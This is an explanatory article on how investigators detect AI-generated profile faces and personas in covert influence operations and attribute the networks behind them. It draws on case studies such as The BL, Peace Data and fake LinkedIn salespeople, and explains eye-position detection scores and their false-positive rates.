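# Detecting and attributing AI-generated personas in influence operations

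## What does it mean to detect an AI-generated persona, and what does it mean to attribute one?

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to shift opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. Governments and commercial firms run these operations, mostly through social media accounts and websites made to look like the work of ordinary citizens, local newspapers or research institutes. Many rely on personas, which are invented people presented as real through a name, picture, biography, voice or body of posts. Since 2019, operators have increasingly created personas with generative models, which are programs trained on large collections of examples to produce images, text, sound or video. A persona is AI-generated if such a model wholly or largely made its face, voice, video or writing.

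Profile pictures were the earliest use of generative AI in fake personas and are still the most common. By 2026, operators were also generating the rest of the persona. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) identified some form of generative AI in every covert network it described. It uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts in which nearly everything is generated. One network from Russia ran Instagram accounts for supposed analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. The same nonexistent people appeared in the profile photographs and in videos speaking to the camera, and they had generated biographies and research articles.

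A persona can also be false even if no part of it is AI-generated. An Iranian network in the same report invented nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates for African audiences, and gave these personas pictures of real local people overlaid with activist symbols. Even a perfect detector of synthetic faces would not have flagged those pictures.

### How the faces are made

Most fake profile faces from 2019 to about 2023 came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is generated or a real photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the generated faces can be mistaken for photographs. The finished generator produces a new face in a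 single pass. If the eyes were in the same position in all its training portraits, they will be in that position in its output too. Each new list of numbers yields a different person, and showing the same person again, from the side or in a kitchen, takes considerable extra work.

Most image generators are now diffusion models, which work by removing noise. During training, the developers add random noise to real pictures in small steps until nothing recognizable remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's estimate, usually guided by a written description. Because these models learn from captioned pictures of every kind, a user can ask for a nurse outside a hospital as easily as for a portrait, and many systems accept a reference picture so that the same face can appear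 in a new scene. Related models generate video. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machine, where the developer can't see what they make.

### Three judgments and an invented example

Media detection means deciding whether a machine produced an image, recording, video or text. Linking means showing that the same people run a set of accounts or sites. Attribution means identifying who those people are, or who sponsors them, with a stated degree of confidence. Each step needs its own evidence, which is easy to overlook when going from a fake face to a fake network to a foreign government.

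An account in the name of Lena Hofbauer, a nurse in Graz, posts every day against Austrian aid to Ukraine. An analyst examines her profile picture and concludes, correctly, that a GAN made it. This establishes only how the picture was made. A real nurse who fears her employer might use a generated face, and so might a seller of diet pills who plans to rename the account next month. Even if Hofbauer does not exist, the analyst cannot tell from the picture whether the person behind the account runs one account or four hundred.

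So the analyst examines the account's behavior. Eleven other accounts opened in the same week, and all twelve post links to the same new website, in the same order, within two minutes of each other. Seven of the eleven use photographs stolen from real people, which media detection would correctly classify as not synthetic. The pattern is suspicious, though supporters of a genuine campaign sometimes agree in a chat group to post the same thing at the same hour. The platform's records also show that all twelve accounts log in from the same two phones, day after day, which is strong evidence of common control.

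The phones belong to a freelance marketer in Valencia, who bought the accounts from a dealer and posts whatever a client sends her through a messaging app. The client's company is not in any register, so investigators know the location and the operator but not the sponsor. They can't conclude that the operation is Spanish from the location of the phones, or that it is Russian from the subject of the posts.

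Such cases do occur. Meta removed a network that originated in France and Spain and targeted audiences in France and seven African countries. Its investigators found links to freelancers who they believed were likely working for Russian individuals to obscure the network's origin. In October 2026, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, a supposed research center in Latin America turned out to have local employees who apparently did honest research and did not know that Russian operators controlled the center through a fabricated identity. Someone who traced the center's staff would have found real local people who were truthful about what they knew.

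The distinction between location, operator and sponsor closely resembles one made in computer security. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates attribution to a machine, to the perpetrator at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. In his hypothetical example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from a woman's hijacked machine in Arkansas. The man typing is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's head recently had dinner with a Russian intelligence officer who complained about the target. Lin argues that the right answer depends on what the person asking wants to do. Blocking the attack requires identifying the machine, while holding a government to account requires identifying the party ultimately responsible, which depends most on legal and political judgment.

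### What Meta means by coordinated inauthentic behavior

Much of the public record consists of takedown reports by Meta, whose central category is coordinated inauthentic behavior. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) applied the term to groups of accounts and Pages that work together to mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines it as a particularly sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate.

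A finding under this policy therefore requires linking and a judgment that the identities are false, but not generated media or a named sponsor. Meta adds the label "foreign interference" when the operators are in a different country from their audience. If a client in Moscow hired a freelancer in Lyon to write for French readers, a literal reading of this location test would class the freelancer as domestic.

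### The kinds of evidence

Content signals are found in what a persona shows or writes, such as a defect in a picture or an error of translation. An English article about Germany on the website of the International Burke Institute, the fabricated think tank behind the Russian personas described above, mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans called their alliance of socialists, liberals and greens the "traffic-light coalition". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains the phrase as a likely machine translation from a Slavic original. The error points to a family of languages, but not to a particular person or group. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes Facebook's view that content is not a reliable signal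 of an influence operation, because deceptive campaigns recycle real posts and real people unwittingly share what the campaigns produce.

Behavioral signals come from how accounts act. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes a case in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022). In 2019 Twitter released data on 940 accounts that it had tied to the Chinese state. The accounts listed locations in many places, but their posting times matched working hours in Beijing. Accounts that had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests, which suggested to Wallis's team that someone had bought them for that purpose.

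Network signals are connections between accounts, such as shared links, followers or targets. Elsewhere in the collection, Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, describes a cluster of Twitter accounts that amplified one another's posts of a video from the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage. This mutual amplification is a network signal. The accounts also all had cartoon cats as profile pictures, which is a content signal.

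Infrastructure evidence consists of the traces an operation leaves in domain registrations, servers, payments, devices and login records. The operators of the Burke Institute network spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, paying in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. In the Chinese case, Twitter noted that some accounts had connected from unblocked addresses in mainland China, where the state blocks Twitter. Wallis treats that access as a possible sign of government collusion, one he could not have found in posting hours alone.

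Provider-side evidence is what an AI company finds in its own records, including prompts, uploaded files and account details. For example, the people promoting the Burke Institute wrote their prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. Readers of the finished English posts would not have seen these prompts.

### Who can see what

No investigator holds all of this evidence. Platforms have login addresses, devices, phone numbers and advertising payments, so they are good at linking accounts. Operators know this, and Meta describes networks that connected through proxy servers, registered phone numbers to match each persona's supposed home and kept separate devices for separate brands. Platforms also cannot see planning that happens elsewhere. Investigators at Twitter, writing in Smith and colleagues, complain that organizers of copied-text campaigns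 often coordinate out of the platform's sight and leave few leads.

AI companies see an operation from the inside, but only the part that passes through their own models. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one user connected to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on a program of "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and the use of AI models on the operators' own machines, where no provider could see it. Such material is unusually good evidence of intent, but it is the user's own account, and people who write status reports have reasons to exaggerate. In the same publication, OpenAI warns that it cannot independently verify what two groups of scammers wrote about their earnings.

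Outside researchers, such as academics, journalists and independent analysts, work mainly from public posts, website records and whatever data platforms release. Elise Thomas, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue who contributed to the work by Smith and colleagues, cautions that these researchers may find the accounts leading an operation but be unable to tell who operates them. Public records occasionally help identify the operator. Wallis's colleague Albert Zhang traced YouTube channels with disinformation about Xinjiang to a company in the region, then found tender documents connecting the company to the regional government.

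Governments have powers that the others lack. Lin describes how US investigators ordinarily subpoena an internet provider for the name of the subscriber behind an IP address, then get a warrant to search that person's computer. Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and informants. Much of what they learn stays secret, so the public has to judge their conclusions without that evidence.

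In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI saw the prompts and passed information to Meta, which found the personas and the payments on its own services. Online traces suggested that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI stated that it could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

### "Likely", "linked to" and other careful words

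Investigators rarely have proof, so their choice of words matters. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out a common scale for US intelligence agencies. On this scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99.

The same rules separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment, which depends on the basis for it, including the amount and quality of the evidence. An analyst might think a certain firm likely runs a network but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant. To keep readers from confusing likelihood with confidence, the directive forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence.

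Companies use this vocabulary more loosely. OpenAI wrote that the accounts promoting the Burke Institute "very likely originated in Russia", but it gave no percentage, and the phrase describes the accounts' origin, not their sponsorship. "Linked to" is vaguer. When Meta reports "links to individuals in Russia", those individuals could have written the posts, paid for them or supplied the accounts. Meta was firmer about another network, which it "attributed" to Russian individuals without naming a client. Some of those individuals were previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, a now-defunct Russian company known for covert campaigns on American social media. Some investigators use formal frameworks to grade such claims.

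Practitioners disagree about how much naming the operator matters. The Twitter investigators in Smith and colleagues argue that strict standards of attribution should not delay disclosure, since knowing how a campaign works often helps more in stopping it than knowing who ordered it. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers naming more important. In *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, he values Meta's reports for making some of the strongest attributions in the field, because people should know if a politician or a marketing firm is deceiving them. Both positions are reasonable given their holders' jobs, since a platform can remove accounts based on linking alone, while voters and courts need to know who is responsible.

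### How far an operation spreads

Reach is a separate matter, and investigators often describe it with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020 and restated in Smith and colleagues. The scale is based on how many platforms an operation is on and how many communities see its content. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, and platforms include newspapers and the pronouncements of celebrities.

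| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | The operation stays on one platform and in one community | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| Two | It is on several platforms without leaving its community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to no response |
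| Three | Several communities share it on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela picked it up |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article with two embedded tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting leaks that Secondary Infektion had planted |
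| Six | It causes a direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles operation |

OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Most of the campaign's posts drew few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

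The rating affects how long investigators can wait before exposing an operation. Nimmo suggests that they may do better to keep watching a Category One or Two operation until they can attribute it with confidence, since early publicity could give it the audience it had failed to find. A Category Five or Six operation is more likely to merit immediate exposure, even if no one knows who runs it.

The scale measures an operation's potential impact using evidence available while the operation is still running, and Nimmo does not offer it as a measure of changed minds or votes. A long campaign can move up and down the scale, so he advises rating its separate moments. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the more basic objection that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and fits others less well. A persona meant to win the trust of a few dozen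 officials could fully succeed and still remain in Category One.

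## How were the first networks with generated faces found, and what tied them to their operators?

The first large network known to use generated faces attracted attention while its profile pictures were still ordinary photographs. The network promoted The BL, short for "The Beauty of Life", a US-registered media outlet that published pro-Trump memes and political news. In October 2019 a staff member at Snopes, a fact-checking site, noticed that The BL's Facebook page gave a house in rural New York State as its base, although many of its administrators were abroad, notably in Vietnam. He and two colleagues soon learned that several former employees of The Epoch Times worked for The BL (Snopes, 2020). The Epoch Times is a newspaper founded and run by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement opposed to the Chinese Communist Party.

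### The BL and its invented Americans

A month later, Snopes' *How a Pro-Trump Network Is Building a Fake Empire on Facebook* (2019) listed more than 300 fake profiles tied to the outlet. The address of the "Robert Henry" profile still contained "duc.liem.77", which suggested that someone had taken over a Vietnamese account and renamed it. "James Roscoe" and "James Anderson" used the same stock photograph. Three administrators of one pro-Trump group used the faces of the actors Glenn Close, Helen Mirren and Julie Walters.

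Snopes linked the profiles by following administrators from one Facebook group to the next. The groups had names such as "USA for President Trump 2020" and existed mainly to share links to The BL's website. Real employees of The BL were often among the first members of a new group and soon became its administrators. Large numbers of fake profiles then joined. In November all the fake administrators of one group disappeared, leaving one of The BL's on-camera hosts as the only administrator. Seven new administrators joined the next day, when only the host's account could add them. This is much better evidence of common control than a shared political line, because outsiders could not have added the administrators.

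According to Snopes' *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019), 282 of the 315 fake profiles had disappeared by mid-December, though Facebook would not say whether it had removed them. More than 400 new profiles with artificially generated portraits had taken their place. These portraits had no original photos to trace, but the new accounts joined the same groups and promoted the same website as the old ones, so anyone watching the groups could link them to the earlier network.

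On December 20, Facebook removed 610 Facebook accounts, 89 Pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts, as its head of security policy announced in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (Gleicher, 2019). About 55 million accounts, most of them outside the United States, followed at least one of the Pages, and the network had spent almost $9.5 million on advertisements.

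Before the announcement, Facebook shared part of the network with two outside teams, one at Graphika, a company that maps social networks, and one at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They called the case Operation FFS, for "Fake Face Swarm". DFRLab (2019) reported that dozens of the accounts had generated profile pictures, the first use on such a scale that either team knew of. The teams recognized the faces by small visual errors. In the portrait of one "Mary Keen", for example, they pointed to inconsistencies in the neckline, the color compression and the background (Good Morning America, *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist*).

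Other accounts in the set had pictures copied from elsewhere online, sometimes of someone whose sex didn't match the account's name. Both kinds of account behaved similarly. The operators had created some in batches a few minutes apart and used a scheduling tool called Postcron to make some post automatically. Many shared almost nothing except articles from The BL, with a few from The Epoch Times. Gleicher told reporters that Facebook had caught the accounts through this kind of behavior, and Black Enterprise's *Facebook Claims The Epoch Times Used Artificial Intelligence to Push Pro-Trump Conspiracies* quotes him as adding that generated pictures do not "actually help them".

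Snopes had reason to be critical of how Facebook handled the network. Facebook said it had known about the network since July 2019, and it had watched for five months while a study it had commissioned was under way. That study relied heavily on Snopes' articles.

### Who was behind The BL?

Facebook linked the network to the Epoch Media Group, the parent company of The Epoch Times, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. Gleicher's announcement gave no evidence for this connection, but Snopes had already published some. The BL used a server registered to Epoch Times Vietnam. After Snopes' first article, someone changed the name on the registration to "The Beauty of Life [formerly known as] Epoch Times Vietnam". The English edition link on Epoch Times Vietnam's website also led to The BL.

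The newspaper's publisher, Stephen Gregory, said in a statement from The Epoch Times (2020) that the group had never been affiliated with The BL, and he asked Facebook for a retraction. He acknowledged that The BL was connected to a company that had once belonged to the group, but said the group had cut ties with that company in October 2018. He also accepted that a former employee had founded The BL and that it had hired other former employees, but argued that this "is not evidence of any connection between the two organizations" (quoted in The Hill's *Facebook, Twitter remove accounts tied to inauthentic pro-Trump network*).

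A Facebook spokesperson then told the conservative website The Post Millennial that executives of The BL had been active administrators of Epoch Media Group Pages until that morning, when Facebook deactivated their accounts. Emmons, in *The Epoch Times denies responsibility for fake Facebook accounts*, offers an innocent explanation: the group had been slow to remove former employees from its Pages.

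Both sides therefore agreed that The BL had grown out of Epoch Times Vietnam, but disagreed about whether the American parent was still involved with it in 2019. The administrator rights count against Gregory, since fourteen months is a long time for the parent to let managers of a company it had cut ties with keep access to its Pages. But they aren't conclusive, because Facebook never published a record of what the executives did with that access, and people are often careless about old permissions.

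In a second removal in August 2020, Facebook took down another 303 accounts and 181 Pages and linked them to Truthmedia, a digital outlet that it then banned. This did not resolve the dispute. Snopes (2020) described Truthmedia as a firm that The Epoch Times, The BL and others had employed to supply fake personas, but in the passage Snopes quoted, Facebook mentioned only "some links" to the network removed in December.

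The motive also remained uncertain. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, told Snopes that he thought The BL was motivated largely by money. He called the personas "slipshod", but noted that they only had to make articles look popular, which didn't require anyone to believe that Robert Henry was real.

### Peace Data and the FBI's tip

The next important case began in 2020, when the FBI told Facebook about the off-platform activity of a group promoting Peace Data, a website that claimed to be an independent news organization. Facebook's investigators found two Pages and 13 accounts, some of which automated systems had already disabled. They passed the set to Graphika, where Nimmo, François and colleagues examined it before the takedown on September 1 (*IRA Again*, 2020).

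Peace Data presented six people as its editors and journalists, and their portraits appeared on Facebook, Twitter and its website. Graphika's analysts concluded with high confidence that a GAN had made all six portraits. When they overlaid the portraits at 35 percent opacity each, the eyes lined up. Portraits by six photographers would normally have produced a blur. Two of the men, "Albert Popescu" and "Alex Lacusta", wore glasses whose arms joined the frame differently on the left and right, a typical error in early GAN images.

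The personas could be linked without the faces, because they all claimed to work for Peace Data. The analysts also found signs that the staff's popularity was fake. "Jake Sullivan", the English editor-in-chief, had two Facebook friends, one of whom was Lacusta. On May 19 the Arabic Page posted an item about energy exports that received eight likes. The next day it reposted the item with nearly the same text and received more than 9,600 likes.

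"Jenny Moly", one of the Arabic editor's friends, also had a face that appeared to come from a GAN. Her account mostly posted links to a YouTube channel offering "emotional comfort and relaxation", apparently run from the United Arab Emirates. She never engaged with Peace Data's material, and Graphika thought the operators had probably acquired her and similar friends for show. An investigator who treated every generated face as part of the operation would have attributed this apparently unrelated channel to a Russian propaganda network.

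The public evidence pointed only weakly to Russia. Facebook listed the Arabic Page's managers as located in Romania and Tunisia. Graphika saw similarities to the Internet Research Agency in the advertisements for freelance writers, and to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in Peace Data's promise to cover untold stories. But many small left-wing websites hire freelancers and make that promise. The attribution came from Facebook, which reported links to "individuals associated with past activity by the Russian Internet Research Agency" without explaining them. The FBI did not publish the basis of its tip either, so outsiders could check that the editors were fake but could not verify the Russian connection.

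Hiring real writers disguised the operators more effectively than the generated faces did. Most of the writers were novices who apparently had no idea whom they were working for. The operators published over 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic. Using native writers avoided the language errors that had exposed earlier Russian campaigns, but, as Nimmo and his colleagues noted, it also left witnesses who could later describe how their editors had behaved.

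The whole effort reached few people. The Arabic Page had about 14,000 likes, many of them probably bought or faked, and the English one had 198.

### A dozen faces in a Chinese network

Three weeks later Facebook removed 155 accounts, 11 Pages, nine groups and six Instagram accounts that posted mainly about Southeast Asia, especially China's interests in the South China Sea. A smaller cluster posed as Americans and both praised and attacked Pete Buttigieg, Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

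Graphika again analyzed the set before the announcement and suspected that 12 of the profile pictures were generated, according to The Next Web's *Facebook removes Chinese network of fake accounts that used AI-generated faces* (2020). The analysts relied on distorted backgrounds and mismatched ears, glasses and hair, and they superimposed nine of the portraits to show that the eyes lined up. They also suspected that the operators had cropped some pictures or put stickers on them to hide their origin. If so, less than a year after Operation FFS, at least one group of operators knew what analysts were looking for.

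Twelve of the 155 accounts in this network, about 8 percent, had generated pictures. Others had photographs stolen from real people, which Graphika traced by searching for the originals.

Facebook attributed the network to "individuals in China" (Nimmo, Eib and Ronzaud, 2020, *Operation Naval Gazing*), the second time it had attributed a network to people there. It classified the case as coordinated inauthentic behavior "on behalf of a foreign or government entity". Because of the "or", that label can also apply to operators with no government behind them. The posts supported Beijing's maritime claims, which makes an official connection plausible, but patriotic volunteers or contractors seeking favor could also have written them.

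### Why operators stopped stealing photographs

A stolen photograph is easy to trace with a reverse image search, in which the user uploads a picture and the search engine looks through its index for copies and close matches. If "James Anderson" of Texas turns out to be a model on a free stock-photo site, the persona is exposed as fake. The search may also find other accounts with the same picture, which can expose several personas at once.

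A stolen photograph can also lead investigators to the victim. In August 2024, CNN and the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research organization, reported on fake pro-Trump accounts on X that used photographs of European fashion influencers. These women could confirm that the accounts were not theirs, but a generated face doesn't belong to a real person who could do the same.

A newly generated portrait usually has no earlier copy for a search engine to find. By 2020 anyone could easily get one from several websites. Some let the user choose the age, sex, ethnicity and expression, so an operator could match a persona to its audience without searching for a suitable person whose photo to steal. Ben Nimmo, who by 2022 led Meta's work on global threat intelligence, told reporters that operators seemed to see generated pictures as a "better way to hide", according to OPB's *AI-generated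 fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022).

Generated faces did not fully protect operators from detection. GAN portraits shared an eye position that stolen photographs lacked, so analysts could recognize them as a type even when they could not trace an individual picture. Some operators also chose faces from a public catalog, where a search could still find them.

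### Collages of real and generated parts

By 2022 one group of operators had combined the two methods. Graphika and researchers at Stanford University were studying covert campaigns that Twitter and Meta had removed, which Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* later described. Several personas had pictures that showed a generated face pasted onto the photographed body of a model, in front of an unrelated background. Graphika had not seen this in an influence operation before and called the pictures "GAN-collages".

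The company examined one of the pictures, which showed a man in business dress and belonged to a persona that posted about the Middle East. On close inspection, the analysts noticed that a water bottle reflected a strong light absent from the rest of the scene, that the edge of the left arm was ragged, and that the face was sharper than the body. A reverse image search found the body in a photo from a 2012 blog post about office fashion. The operators had erased an Australian coaching firm's web address from the photo. Another search found the background on the website of the University of Baghdad's political science college, which would have suited a persona from the region.

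The operators had moved and resized the face in the picture, so the usual check on eye position did not work directly. The analysts cropped the picture to center the face again and overlaid four randomly generated faces, and the eyes aligned almost exactly. They judged the face "likely" to be generated, partly because the same people had used GAN faces elsewhere in the operation. They were using what they knew about the network to interpret the picture, rather than using the picture to find the network. This reasoning is sound as long as nobody then cites the picture as independent evidence that the account belonged to the network.

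The operators hid the face with a collage, but this left investigators two stolen photographs to trace. They also reused the collage on a fake Facebook account, with a filter that made it look like a drawing, and the matching features and shirt collar connected the two personas. Graphika considered the technique too laborious for a large operation at the time, though it expected better free editing tools to change that. Its longer-term concern was that collages take analysts longer to examine and leave them less sure of their conclusions.

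### Two-thirds of networks

In December 2022 Meta reported that more than two-thirds of the influence operations it had disrupted that year included accounts with profile pictures likely made by a GAN. Three years earlier, dozens of such faces in one network had been a novelty.

The figure counts networks, so it doesn't show what share of fake accounts used generated faces. The Chinese network of 2020 would have been counted because of 12 pictures. The figure also covers only the operations Meta caught. It would overstate how common generated faces were among networks if they made networks easier to catch, and understate it if they made networks harder to catch. Meta's investigators looked at a "combination of behavioral signals", according to The Internet Patrol, a consumer website. This suggests that investigators often noticed the faces in networks they already suspected, as in the earlier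 cases.

### Can the style of a profile picture identify an operation?

An analyst might learn something from what a picture shows, even without knowing how it was made. Bastos (2025), in *Visual Identities in Troll Farms*, tested this on Twitter's archive of accounts removed between 2017 and 2022 for their part in 57 influence operations. The archive covered 115,474 accounts, and he could still download profile pictures for 40,407 of them. He used image-recognition software to code each picture for features such as gender, race, emotion, camera angle and sensuality. He did not test whether any of the faces were generated, and he noted that many pictures seemed to be stock photographs of celebrities and models.

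The operations had recognizable styles of profile picture. Internet Research Agency accounts aimed at Americans favored homemade snapshots of smiling people and pictures of attractive young women. An Indonesian campaign used young men who looked like Korean pop singers. In one campaign aimed at Iranians, 77 percent of the profiles had drawings or cartoons.

Bastos then tested how well such features predict which operation an account belonged to. His main model explained about a quarter of the variation when it included each user's claimed location, and less than a tenth without it. Claimed location largely reflects the audience an operation wants to reach, so much of the model's predictive power came from information about the target audience and little from the pictures. The coding of the pictures was also rough, since the better of his two classifiers was right about 65 percent of the time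 when it labeled a picture sensual.

Predicting who ran a campaign worked even less well. At the level of whole campaigns, the model appeared to explain 91 percent of the variation in source, but only 54 percent after the standard correction for the number of variables. With only a few dozen campaigns and many variables, a model can fit well by chance. This one was not statistically significant (p = 0.136), and Bastos rejected the hypothesis.

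He is more optimistic about spotting operations at the level of individual accounts, and suggests combining visual features with account data in early-warning systems. His data alone cannot support that, because every account in the archive came from an operation. The study shows that some troll farms differ from others in the images they choose, but not that any differ from ordinary Twitter users, who also choose selfies, flags and pop stars.

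### A thousand salespeople who do not exist

In December 2021 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory received a LinkedIn message from "Keenan Ramsey", who claimed to sell communications software for RingCentral. The profile picture showed a woman with an earring in only one ear, hair that dissolved into the background and eyes in the exact center of the picture. *This salesperson does not exist* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2022) describes what the researcher and a colleague found when they looked further.

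A search for Ramsey's picture found the same face, with a different background, on a website that supplies generated portraits. Dozens of other supposed RingCentral salespeople also had faces that looked generated, and every "About" section that wasn't blank contained the same copied description of the company. LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" feature then led the researchers to similar profiles at other firms. They stopped after finding 1,003 accounts, which together listed at least 63 current employers.

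To check their visual judgment, the researchers sent 975 of the pictures to Sensity, a company with software for detecting GAN images. Sensity rated 968 of them more than 90 percent likely to be generated. This supports the researchers' selection, but because they had picked the pictures for looking generated, it doesn't show how many better fakes they missed. They expected to have missed some.

These accounts were used for sales, though they showed almost every sign that had marked the political networks. They came in large, linked groups and belonged to invented people with false careers and degrees, including 53 degrees from New York University. They joined groups and liked more than 60,000 posts. Ramsey's message was a sales pitch, and a real RingCentral employee followed it up a few days later. Some marketing firms openly advertised "AI-generated avatars" for finding customers, and some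 profiles had apparently passed from one client to the next, with the listed employer changed each time.

A generated face, or even a cluster of a thousand of them, is therefore little evidence that a network is political. Investigators identified The BL and Peace Data as political campaigns by reading the posts and following the links, and in Peace Data's case the FBI had told Facebook where to look.

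The LinkedIn study also did not fully establish who was responsible. RingCentral told NPR's Shannon Bond that it had no record of employees with the names on the accounts. Goldstein and DiResta concluded only that Ramsey's message was tied to the company "knowingly or unknowingly". A business that hires an outside firm to find customers may never ask how the firm does it, and can deny involvement if someone finds out. Other profiles listed past jobs at companies such as Coca-Cola and AT&T, apparently to look respectable, so the employer named on a profile did not reliably show who was paying for it.

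## Can a generated profile picture be recognized from the image alone?

The aligned eyes that gave away Peace Data's editors came from the way Nvidia trained StyleGAN, its family of GANs for faces. The training set, FFHQ, held 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. StyleGAN's developers used software to align and crop every portrait, as described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). The eyes therefore sat at almost the same point in every picture, and so in StyleGAN's output too. From February 2019 anyone could get such a face from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that showed a new one each time the page loaded.

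People began overlaying portraits to reveal this pattern soon after the website launched. *BLADERUNNER* (Wong, 2022) traces the technique to a YouTuber who superimposed generated faces in 2019 and got one generic face. But an overlay requires several suspect pictures and a person to look at the result. Wong wrote software that can test a single picture by checking whether its facial features are in the same positions as those in known StyleGAN images.

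### A score for eye position

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, reduced the idea to one number, which they call GANEyeDistance. Face-recognition software finds the center of each eye and expresses its position as a fraction of the picture's width and height. The reference positions are averages over 10,000 faces from a company that sells generated portraits. If d_L is the distance from the left eye to its reference position, and d_R is the same distance for the right eye, the score is

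G = (d_L + d_R) / (2√2)

No two points in a square with sides of length 1 are more than √2 apart, so G always falls between 0 and 1. A picture in which the software finds no face, or more than one, automatically gets a G of 1.

Suppose the left eye in a 400 by 400 pixel profile picture is 4 pixels to the side of its reference position and 3 pixels below it. The straight-line distance is 5 pixels, or 0.0125 of the picture's width. The right eye is off by 6 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically, a distance of 10 pixels, or 0.025. The two fractions add up to 0.0375, and dividing by 2√2 (about 2.83) gives a G of 0.013. Yang and his colleagues treat any picture with a G below 0.02 as a candidate, which would include this one and a photograph of a real person whose eyes were in the same place.

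### Why most of the flagged pictures were real

The score detects nearly all known StyleGAN faces. At a threshold of 0.02, it detected all 10,000 of the company's portraits and 99.4 percent of the pictures from 1,420 Twitter accounts that the researchers had already identified as using generated faces.

The researchers then applied the detector to 254,275 accounts from a random sample of tweets posted on June 1, 2023, and it flagged 1,181. Two of the researchers examined each flagged picture for defects such as earrings that merged into the ear. They agreed that 54 were highly likely to be generated and that 113, including those 54, were at least likely to be. These counts are 0.021 and 0.044 percent of the sampled accounts. On a day with 40 million active accounts, that would be roughly 8,500 to 17,900 accounts.

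Only 5 to 10 percent of the pictures that scored below 0.02 were actually generated (54 or 113 out of 1,181), because generated faces were so rare. At the higher estimate, about 440 in a million accounts would have one, and the test would find nearly all of them. But it would also wrongly flag about 0.42 percent of the other accounts, which is some 4,200 accounts, almost ten times as many as it would correctly flag.

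The same test is far more useful on accounts that are already under suspicion. Suppose a platform finds 200 accounts that log in from the same few phones, half with StyleGAN faces and half with stolen portraits. In the Twitter sample, the test wrongly flagged about 1.3 percent of pictures with exactly one detectable face. It would flag 99 of the generated faces and, at that rate, one or two of the stolen ones, so nearly every flag would be correct. The investigators of the early takedowns were mostly checking accounts they already suspected, which is why eye alignment worked well for them.

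### What the accounts were doing

The 1,420 known accounts are not a random sample, because Yang and colleagues, along with an independent researcher on Twitter, noticed them in groups between November 2022 and January 2024. The largest group, with 1,066 accounts, reposted material from the same set of accounts, including those of Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr., President Biden and a distributor of Japanese cartoons. Yang and colleagues could not work out why. Another 246 accounts replied to strangers with fake screenshots of Musk's posts that led to scam websites. A group of 67 posted text from ChatGPT, recognizable by phrases such as "as an AI language model". Smaller groups posted spam or promoted a single user.

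About 60 percent of the pictures examined in this collection had clear defects. Assessing the rest depended more on eye position and on what the accounts did, including whom they followed and how closely their activity matched.

### A larger search with a trained classifier

*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same kind of face in a much larger sample: 14,989,385 profile pictures from accounts that posted on Twitter between March 7 and 15, 2023. Software first discarded the 57 percent of pictures that had no face or one that was too small. A neural network then scored each remaining picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be generated.

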